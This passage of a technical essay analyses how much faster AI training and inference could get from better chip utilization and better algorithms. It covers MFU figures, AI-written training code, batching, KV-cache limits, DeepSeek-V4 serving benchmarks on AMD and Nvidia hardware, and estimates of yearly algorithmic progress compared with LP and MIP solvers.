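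Byrnes also argues that much of the work only keeps utilization where it is. Faster chips and bigger clusters make it harder to keep every unit busy. Suppose a company runs at 40% of peak speed this year, and next year runs at 40% again on a larger cluster of newer chips. Without a year of tuning, the new cluster might have run at only 25%, but an outsider would credit the whole gain in speed to hardware.

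PaLM reached 46% of its chips' peak speed in 2022, and Llama 3 reached about 41% in 2024 on faster chips and a larger cluster. Tuning helps when the hardware stays the same. Between January and December 2024, better Nvidia software raised GPT-3 training on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% of peak, which made it 57% faster. A second year at that rate would bring it to 85%, and a third to 133%, which is impossible. There are already signs of slowing, as Patel and Nishball found only slight gains for Llama 3 8B between November 2024 and April 2025.

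Most of the disagreement is about how much faster the software can get before it reaches the ceiling. Byrnes thinks tuning could make a slapdash first version 20 times faster, and that a factor of about 3 may still be left many months later. One critic replied that 20 is far too high, since the MFU of large published runs has varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Both can be right, because large runs begin with software that Nvidia and others have already tuned for years, while a researcher's first attempt may run at a few percent of peak.

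Speeding up one routine also speeds up the whole program by less. Byrnes cites the original FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, which made some training programs about three times faster. But in He and colleagues' profile, attention now takes a sixth of the compute time, so making it three times faster would speed up the computation by only 12%.

Another objection is that hardware and tuning are hard to separate, as they were for solvers. New chips have features, such as 4-bit arithmetic, that take software work to use. That work raises the peak speed a program can use, so the 100% limit doesn't apply to it. But the gain from using fewer bits is also limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the peak by four, and going to 1 bit would multiply it by at most 16, if the model could still learn.

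### Training code written by AI

If the ceiling argument is right, AI systems that write faster code should speed up untuned programs a lot and tuned ones only a little, which is what has happened so far.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. In 2025 it found a better way to split up a large matrix product used in Google's Gemini models. The routine became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law shows what share f of the training time the routine must have taken:

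f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 5%

Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

He and colleagues had AI agents write whole training programs from scratch. The agents had to reproduce the results of existing software bit for bit before they could change the calculation to make it faster. In one test, the new program overtook Megatron-LM, Nvidia's standard training software, after about ten hours. In three longer runs, models trained with the AI-written programs had about the same loss as models trained with the usual software. The gains were modest for dense models on H100s, where people had already done the most tuning, and larger elsewhere.

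| Starting point | Speedup from AI-written code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix routine for Gemini | 1.23 times for the routine, 1.01 for training | Google DeepMind |
| Megatron-LM, dense models on H100 | 1.05 to 1.09 times | He and colleagues |
| Megatron-LM, mixture of experts on H100 | 1.18 times | He and colleagues |
| Standard software on Huawei Ascend chips | 1.16 to 1.33 times | He and colleagues |

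Companies with less specialized software have gained more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the drug-discovery software company Schrödinger ran its models of atomic forces about four times faster. At Meta, *KernelEvolve* (2025) produced routines that ran 1.5 to 2 times faster on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. In *JAXBench* (2026), the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote five routines for Google's TPU chips, and its versions ran about 3.8 times faster on average than the compiler's.

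The largest gain comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each of its new models to speed up code that trains a small model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the average speedup rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. If the whole 52-fold speedup came from higher utilization, the original code must have run at less than 2% of peak. Some of it may instead have come from doing less arithmetic. Either way, the result is better evidence of how slow the starting code was than of how much a well-tuned training run could gain.

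### How much room is left?

A large dense run at 40% MFU could become 2.5 times faster before reaching the 100% limit, or 1.6 to 2 times faster before reaching the 65% to 80% that supercomputers achieve when solving large dense linear systems. The table shows the headroom from other starting points. It uses ceilings of 75%, which is about the speed of the matrix products alone in He and colleagues' tests, and 54%, which is the best benchmark result for a large model.

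| Starting point | To 100% | To 75% | To 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense run, 40% | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Average of 608 Nvidia jobs, 25% | 4 times | 3 times | 2.2 times |
| Beam running smoothly, 21% | 4.8 times | 3.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Beam over the whole 21.9 days, 13% | 7.8 times | 5.9 times | 4.2 times |

The larger factors for Beam are probably out of reach for a mixture-of-experts model. In work by He and colleagues, agents spent 36 rounds improving a smaller one, on only eight chips, and finished at 27.6% of peak speed. Beam could still gain a good deal from steadier running. If its whole training had matched the 92% productive time of its last stretch, and the chips had always run at their steady 21% of peak, it would have finished about 1.5 times faster without any change to the mathematics.

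## How much of a chip's peak speed does AI inference use?

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It can use less than 1% of a chip's peak speed even with good software, compared with 20% to 55% for most published training runs. The share depends on how many people the chip serves at once and how fast each needs an answer.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. The model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode).

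Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters in 8-bit form, so its weights take up 70 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and do 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second. To reach that peak speed, it must do about 590 operations for every byte it reads.

Prefill easily provides that many, because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together and each token needs two operations per parameter. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the chip does 16,384 operations for each byte of weights, so its arithmetic speed limits prefill, as it does training.

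Decode is different because each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights to produce one token:

3.35 trillion bytes per second ÷ 70 billion bytes per token ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each token takes 140 billion operations, so at 48 tokens per second the chip does about 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.34% of its peak. A chip with ten times the peak speed and the same memory would still produce 48 tokens per second. Memory also limits sparse solvers, and first-order linear programming codes reach about 1% of a GPU's peak.

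For decode, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis also recommends measuring the share of memory bandwidth that a program uses. Its *Model FLOPs utilization* calls this share model bandwidth utilization (MBU) and describes it as often the less misleading figure. In the example, MBU is 100%, so tuning could speed up this decode only by reducing the bytes read per token.

### Batching, and the memory each user needs

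Serving several users together, called batching, lets the chip read the weights once for all of them. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. If nothing else used memory, the chip could produce a token for each of about 295 users in those 21 milliseconds and run at peak speed.

But the chip also has to store data for each user. Attention uses all the earlier tokens, and recomputing their data every time would be very slow, so the chip stores two lists of numbers for every token in every layer, a key for the comparison and a value that holds the information to pass on. These stored lists are called the KV cache. A model shaped like Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each. In 16-bit form that is 328 kilobytes per token, or 2.7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens.

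An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. After loading the weights it has 10 gigabytes left, enough for three such conversations. Each user gets about 43 tokens per second, and the chip runs at 0.9% of peak. Eight linked H100s have 570 gigabytes left, enough for 212 conversations. The chips also have to read each user's stored data at every step, so

tokens per second per user = total bandwidth ÷ (weights + users × stored data per user)

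The table applies this formula to the eight chips, ignoring the time they spend exchanging results.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 46 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 277 | 346 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 131 | 820 | 5.8% |
| 212 (memory full) | 42 | 1,110 | 7.9% |

More memory would add little, because each extra user also requires reading another 2.7 gigabytes per token. Even with unlimited memory, the chip would level off at about 9% of its peak speed.

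Shrinking the stored data helps much more. If keys and values took a tenth of the space, the eight chips could serve about 2,100 users at the same 42 tokens per second and reach 79% of peak, about what the best large matrix products reach. Model designers are moving in this direction. DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model family, stores its keys and values in 90% less memory than its predecessor, according to *Build with DeepSeek V4 Using NVIDIA Blackwell and GPU-Accelerated Endpoints*. It also needs 73% fewer operations per token.

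### Throughput against speed per user

The share of peak varies 24-fold across the table, even though every row describes the same chips, model and software. An operator can choose any of these points, so a single utilization figure without the speed per user is little evidence of how good the software is.

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, plots such curves as tokens per second per GPU against tokens per second per user. On one curve in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts output per GPU about 30-fold, from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Throughput varies even more on Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a total of 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 31.9 per user, and 804 tokens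 per second with five requests, or 160.9 per user.

Comparisons between chips also depend on the chosen point. According to vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, each Vera Rubin GPU has five times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the older GB200 and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Published gains for Vera Rubin range from about 2 to 30 times. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports 1.95 times the speed of the GB300, the generation in between. vLLM measured 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU at equal speed per user. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) claims up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on sessions of AI coding agents.

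NVIDIA (2026) shows how the gain can exceed any improvement in the hardware's specifications. NVIDIA required at least 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, 48 GB300 chips could handle only 48 requests, one per chip, and produced 46 tokens per second per chip. Vera Rubin handled 1,024 requests on 32 chips and produced 1,294 tokens per second per chip, 28 times as many. The gain per kilowatt was 11 times, because Vera Rubin chips use more power. The required speed was near the older chip's limit, where throughput falls steeply, but well within the newer chip's range. At 10 tokens per second for each user, the gap would probably be much smaller.

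Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to a chip's value for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index by the research group Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### How serving software raises the curve

The main serving techniques each relieve a different bottleneck.

Continuous batching fills idle places in a batch by giving each one to a new request at the next step. Suppose four requests start together, three with answers of 100 tokens and one with an answer of 1,000. If the software waits for all four to finish before starting new ones, it runs 1,000 steps with four places each and uses only 1,300 of the 4,000 places.

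**Paged storage** lets more users fit in memory. Simple software reserves space for the longest conversation it allows. If that is 32,768 tokens and the average conversation has 4,096, seven eighths of the reserved space is wasted, and the eight H100s can hold 53 users instead of 424. Paged software assigns small blocks as each conversation grows. More accurate memory budgets can also help a system that is already fast. In PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, describe how such budgets let the decode machines handle larger batches before running out of space.

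**Speculative decoding** gets more tokens out of each pass through the weights. A small, cheap model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the correct ones up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. If it makes three guesses and each has a 70% chance of being accepted, a pass yields on average

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ ≈ 2.5 tokens

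The chip does the arithmetic for four tokens to get 2.5, so it discards more than a third of the work. This is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle, but not when a large batch already keeps them busy. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the technique raised throughput several-fold at high speeds per user but lowered it at the high-throughput end of the curve. The benefit also depends on small details. SGLang's developers raised the acceptance rate from 0.57 to 0.70 with a one-line fix to a number format. With three guesses, that would increase the yield from 2.1 to 2.5 tokens per pass.

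**Separate machines for prefill and decode** keep long prompts from delaying other users. On one H100, reading an 8,192-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 0.58 seconds. Other users on that chip get no tokens meanwhile unless the software breaks the prompt into pieces. Separation also lets the operator tune each group of machines for what limits it, arithmetic or memory. However, the machines must then send each conversation's keys and values over the network. SemiAnalysis estimates that separation makes Nvidia's B200 about 1.5 times faster on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

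**Lower precision** raises both ceilings. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the bytes per token, so the single user in the first example could get 96 tokens per second. It also doubles the peak arithmetic speed on chips such as AMD's MI355X. The model's accuracy limits how far precision can be lowered.

Mixture-of-experts models also need their experts spread over many chips. When a chip holds many experts, each expert may get only a few tokens per step, so the chip does little arithmetic for each weight it reads. Spreading them out leaves each chip with only a few experts, for which it can collect tokens from many more users. This requires very fast links between chips. Shan and colleagues credit this technique for the lead of Nvidia's GB300 system, which connects 72 GPUs directly.

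Even with all this, decode for a single user runs much slower than memory bandwidth allows. GLM-5, another large Chinese model, reads about 42 gigabytes per token in 8-bit form. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 1,500 tokens per second. The fastest conventional 8-bit result on InferenceX was 136 tokens per second, even though some tests used speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis blames the delay in starting and synchronizing thousands of small GPU programs. It also notes that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each chip generation, while memory latency, the wait for the first byte, has not improved.

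TileRT, a newer program, launches the whole decode as one program that stays on the GPU. It reached 494 tokens per second, about a third of the limit, but each group of eight GPUs serves only one request at a time. With 8,192-token prompts, TileRT completed 160 tokens per second per GPU, compared with about 240 for a GB300 system that served 12 requests at 154 tokens per second each.

### The 110-fold speedup on AMD's MI355X

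The best-documented case of software tuning for inference is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* tracks its speed on a server with eight AMD MI355X GPUs. Every request had an 8,192-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, and the throughput figures count both. On 25 April the server processed 20.4 tokens per second per GPU, at 2.4 tokens per second per user. By 21 May, AMD's engineers had made 31 sets of changes to SGLang, the serving software, and the same server processed 2,256 tokens per second per GPU, at 9.4 per user, a 110.5-fold speedup in 26 days.

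The table shows how quickly the improvement came, in tokens per second per GPU.

| Date in 2026 | 8 requests at once | At 10 tokens per second per user | At 20 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 20 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 2 May | 116 | 169 | 61 |
| 4 May | 153 | 328 | 139 |
| 10 May | 233 | 1,208 | 361 |
| 21 May | 348 | 2,162 | 876 |

The April run handled 8 requests at once, and the record run handled 256. With 8 requests in both, the speedup is 17 times. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from increasing the batch to 256 requests, which the April software could not have served at a tolerable speed. The April software's best throughput at any batch size was 67 tokens per second per GPU, one thirty-third of the May figure, and at that throughput each user got less than one token per second.

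Faster steps also benefit each user, and an operator can use that gain to serve more users. With 8 requests, throughput tripled between 2 and 21 May. At a fixed 10 tokens per second per user, throughput rose 13-fold because faster steps left time to serve a much larger batch.

### How much of the speedup was an untuned start?

When the model came out, SGLang on AMD chips could not run its 4-bit weights, so the first test used 8 bits. Much of the computation also ran on slow general-purpose PyTorch code. Shan and colleagues attribute the 5.7-fold gain in the first week almost entirely to replacing that code with routines written for the chip. Switching to 4 bits halves the bytes and doubles the peak speed, so it can explain at most a factor of 2. ATOM, AMD's own serving program, could at first handle only one conversation at a time.

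Nvidia's software had problems too. A routine in its TensorRT-LLM program was written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's are 7,168 wide. Engineers removed the check that rejected the model but didn't fix the routine, and for over a week the program's default settings produced corrupted answers. But the open-source programs worked on Nvidia chips from the first day, so their later gains are a better guide to what tuning adds to a working system.

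| System | Period | Condition | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 with vLLM | April to 5 June | 50 tokens per second per user | about 1.7 |
| GB300 with SGLang | April to June | 40 per user, no speculative decoding | 2.1 |
| GB300 with SGLang | April to June | 80 per user, speculative decoding | 2.6 |
| B300 with SGLang | April to June | 30 per user, no speculative decoding | 2.9 |

PyTorch's headline figure for the GB300 is a fivefold gain at 50 tokens per second per user, from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU. Only the higher figure uses speculative decoding, so the gain includes the effect of adding it.

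If ordinary tuning gives a factor of 1.7 to 3 in this period, then the untuned start accounts for a factor of roughly 35 to 65 in AMD's 110-fold speedup. This estimate is rough because the AMD figures come from much lower speeds per user, but a comparison of the hardware supports it. The MI355X has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, 1.6 times the memory and 12% more arithmetic. Yet in late May, after that speedup, the B200 was still about five times faster at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user.

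CPLEX made a similar jump with version 6.5, when its developers added techniques that had already been published. Similarly, AMD's engineers mostly wrote versions of routines that already existed for Nvidia chips. CPLEX's jump came later, seven years after the first version in Bixby's test, but linear programming solvers also made their fastest gains early on.

### Where the gains flattened

The gains on the GB300 stopped quickly. In early July, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* showed 10,332 tokens per second per GPU at 47 tokens per second per user, slightly below the June result at about the same speed per user.

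The MI355X reached 1,389 tokens per second per GPU at 47 tokens per second per user. About six weeks earlier, on 21 May, it had reached 393 at 40 per user and 140 at 50, so its throughput at 47 had grown by a factor of between 3.5 and 10. Speculative decoding, which began working on AMD chips in late May, probably accounts for part of the increase. The GB300 was still 7.4 times faster. AMD (2026) reported in June that ATOM matched or beat the B200 and B300 at most speeds per user, but InferenceX had not yet accepted those results, and Shan and colleagues point out that ATOM has no production customers.

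InferenceX then changed its main test, which makes the same record hard to follow. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the new test, which replays real sessions of coding agents. Half of the requests in the DeepSeek-V4 runs had prompts longer than 88,000 tokens, and most of each prompt repeated text the system had already processed. Software can store the keys and values for that text instead of recomputing them. The new test led developers to make more than 70 changes to serving programs.

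Token counts from this test greatly overstate how much the chip computes, because they include tokens read from storage. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 GB300 vs MI355X*, the GB300 processes 67,911 tokens per second per chip at 78 tokens per second per user, about six times the June figure on the old test. If 95% of those tokens came from storage, the chip computed only about 3,400 per second. The same page puts the GB300 1.2 to 1.9 times ahead of the MI355X, a much smaller lead than in July, though the change of test may explain some of the drop.

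Well-tuned systems have kept improving, but in smaller steps. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that in August the MI355X matched the B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar, and that new vLLM code put the B200 ahead again within a week. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's software improved performance by up to 1.6 times between two rounds of the MLPerf benchmark. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single user's speed on one GB300 rack rose 1.4 times in about a month, from 596 to 848 tokens per second.

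### How much headroom is left?

The GB300's June result of 11,200 tokens per second on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable example of a tuned deployment. The model takes about 98 billion operations per token, leaving out the comparisons in attention, so this speed needs about 1,100 trillion operations per second. That is 24% of the chip's 8-bit peak of 4,500 trillion and 7% of its 4-bit peak of 15,000 trillion. The model uses 4 bits for its experts and 8 bits for attention, so the fair percentage lies between the two.

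The headroom depends on which limit applies. The table keeps the model, chip and speed per user fixed. For the arithmetic limits, it uses a ceiling of 54% of the chip's peak speed, the best benchmark result for training a large model.

| Assumption | Remaining speedup |
|---|---|
| Decode sets the limit and already uses 60% of memory bandwidth, like the best supercomputers on sparse problems | 1.7 times |
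| Arithmetic sets the limit, all of it in 8 bits | 2.2 times |
| Arithmetic sets the limit, half of it in 4 bits | 3.4 times |
| Arithmetic sets the limit, all of it in 4 bits | 7.4 times |

A range of about 1.7 to 3.4 times seems most plausible for a tuned deployment. The 7.4 figure would require running attention in 4 bits without losing accuracy, and it ignores the memory limit on decode. The 60% figure is a guess, because nobody has published the GB300's bandwidth use in these tests. The chip may also keep software from reaching full bandwidth. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Amazon's Trainium3 chip reaches its peak memory bandwidth on small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do.

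Another 1.6-times gain like Nvidia's would use up nearly all the room for improvement at the low end of that range. A system like the MI355X in late May, which was five times slower than the B200 on similar hardware, could perhaps still have become 8 to 17 times faster. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also warns that the MI355X and H200 in its own tests may have more room to improve because its staff set them up without the vendors' engineers.

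Commercial services can also leave chips idle when these benchmarks would keep them busy. If a service buys enough chips for its busiest hour and average traffic is half that peak, the chips do half the work they could. Filling the quiet hours with jobs that can wait would double the output without changing the code that runs the model.

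## How much could AI gain beyond better use of the chip?

Better use of the chip could probably make a well-run training job 1.4 to 2.5 times faster and a tuned inference service 1.7 to 3.4 times faster. Larger gains have to come from doing less arithmetic for the same result, which in training means the same capability. Estimates of the reduction AI developers achieve each year range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

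### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

Researchers usually express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = operations the old method needs ÷ operations the new method needs, for the same capability

If an old recipe takes 10²⁴ operations to reach some test score and a new one takes 10²³, the gain is a factor of 10. Chip utilization doesn't affect the gain, because the formula counts operations, not seconds.

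The OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained well-known image classifiers, mostly from public code, and counted the operations needed to train each one to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in AI. AlexNet needed 44 times as many operations as EfficientNet, from 2019. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the total gain of 44 times compares with 11 times from Moore's law over the same period.

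Small choices change this figure a lot. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how fast a network learns, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold.

Language models are too expensive to retrain one by one, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a formula to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023:

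loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Loss is the model's error when it predicts the next token of a standard text. The formula assumes that parameters and training tokens each become more effective at a steady yearly rate. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so if a year's progress makes each parameter 1.5 times as effective and each token twice as effective, a model needs a third of the operations to reach the same loss. In the best fit, the required operations halve about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

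Test scores are harder to use than loss, because most tests stop being informative within a few years, and a weak model and a far weaker one can both score 0%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore put many tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Anson Ho, who worked on both language model studies, lists the results in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. The main method gives a 6-fold efficiency gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two other methods give 10-fold and 20-fold gains.

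The fastest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, drew a line through the models that had reached a given capability with the least training compute so far. This measures how quickly others catch up after someone first reaches a capability. A critic points out that some of the starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, were inefficient for their time, which makes the later drop look steeper.

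In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that some took considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Reflection's Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

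### How an old idea can look like new progress

The gain that Ho's 2024 study measured comes to about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual ideas behind it. They took a small language model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much training it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the training needed by less than a factor of 2.

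The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for a modern model over an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

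Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as many to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both models' results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

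The benefit of following the Chinchilla rule also grows with scale. A developer can use a given amount of training compute to train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. A 2020 study led by Kaplan favored large models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
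| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the total. This matters for any estimate of yearly progress. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the operations of an old one, and its advantage doubles whenever the training budget grows tenfold. If a company adopts it and then only buys more chips, its efficiency gain over the old design rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times as its budget grows tenfold and then tenfold again. Training budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, the unchanged design would appear to become about 1.5 times more efficient each year measured against the old design, but would show no progress measured against itself.

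Solver speedups also depend on problem size. For example, multigrid's advantage grows as the grid gets finer. LP and MIP benchmarks avoid this effect by keeping the problems fixed.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three changes that help at any size together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. One of the three was FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the operation count, so part of the 3.5 comes from better use of the chip.

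### Is scale the whole explanation?

Ho accepts much of this criticism of the 2024 study but has doubts about the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the conclusion is about budgets roughly 100,000 times larger. Using an earlier version of the paper, Ho got a gain of over 20,000 times at 10²³ operations, so the total is sensitive to small changes in the curves. Gundlach and colleagues also say that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better, since hardly anyone has studied how to scale them.

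Their list of components is also short. A critic counted more than 40 techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments left out, including an optimizer called Muon that may give a factor of 2 on its own. Gundlach replied that the paper set out to explain progress only up to early 2023. The overlap they measured also suggests that combining 40 techniques would give much less than the product of their separate gains.

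The best evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation comes from recent progress. An idea that improves with scale produces new gains only while training budgets grow, and Ho notes that capabilities rose during the past year without much growth in training compute. Kaplan's account of the Claude models supports the same conclusion. So something other than the Transformer's growing advantage must explain a good part of the progress since 2024. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency, counting post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

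### How much comes from better data?

A rate of 10 times a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms produced this gain, because the two models have broadly similar designs, and thinks most of it came from better data. Early developers trained on barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite text, generate new text with other models, and pay specialist companies large sums for examples. One such company, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue.

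Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train, a saving of about 33 times if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Like distillation, the meat company's LP solver saves work by starting from an earlier answer, but that doesn't make its algorithm faster.

Better data could also explain a gap between models that use neither technique. DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2021, needs about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test, even though DeepMind split that compute between model size and training data by the older, worse rule. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously accounts for this. Steven Byrnes, who made the ceiling argument about utilization, takes it as a sign of better data, though DeepMind may also have had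 unpublished methods.

Better data help much more on tests of knowledge and reasoning than on predicting a fixed collection of text. This probably explains part of the gap between the 2024 study, which used loss on fixed text, and the later studies, which used test scores. Gundlach and colleagues allow at most a factor of 3 for data in their small-scale total, because most older web collections differ by no more than that. One newer collection reportedly gives a factor of 10.

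### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes sorts progress in language models by kind, and the kinds have very different prospects.

| Kind of progress | Example | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | better optimizers and layers | the Transformer, plus perhaps 10 times since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | storing less for each token | very important, no number |
| Tuning for the chip | FlashAttention, lower precision | large at first, then capped |
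| Better data | curated or generated text, distillation | important on benchmarks, little effect on loss |
| New kinds of training | practice on problems with checkable answers | hard to express as efficiency |

Byrnes uses the breakdown to question claims of faster gains. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gain at about 4 times a year. Over the seven years Amodei had then been working on such models, that would compound to about 16,000 times, which Byrnes considers far too high for learning methods alone. Others reply that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that progress was slower in earlier years.

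A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, on eight H100s for three hours. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware, tuning and different data, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit and nanochat on a curated educational collection. The gain from better learning methods must therefore be well below 2.5 times a year.

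The nanoGPT speedrun removes most of these complications. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. Nobody can gain from better data or a bigger budget. Early records came easily. In 2024, installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard AI programming library, made training 9% faster. An analysis that compared the records with the amount of code behind them found that improvements had become smaller and took more code. They had not stopped, though, and two more came in one week. Because the contest measures time, it doesn't separate gains from better use of the chip from gains from doing fewer operations. The model is also too small to benefit from ideas that help only at scale.

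### Solvers and AI, year by year

The table converts these results into yearly rates on fixed hardware, next to the solver records. A rate of 1.12 means 12% a year.

| Record | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP software, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 |
| LP software, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.12 |
| MIP software, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.22 |
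| Image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Language models, loss on fixed text | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Same period, rebuilt by Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Same, for a budget of only 10¹⁶ operations | 2012–2023 | about 20 | 1.3 |
| Language models, test scores, Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | not given | 6 |
| Catching up with earlier models, MIRI | 2023–2025 | not given | 16 to 60 |

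AI software appears to improve much faster than solvers only when training budgets grow or when researchers measure progress by test scores instead of loss. With a small fixed budget, its efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is close to the 1.22 for MIP software and below the rate that Moore's law gave hardware.

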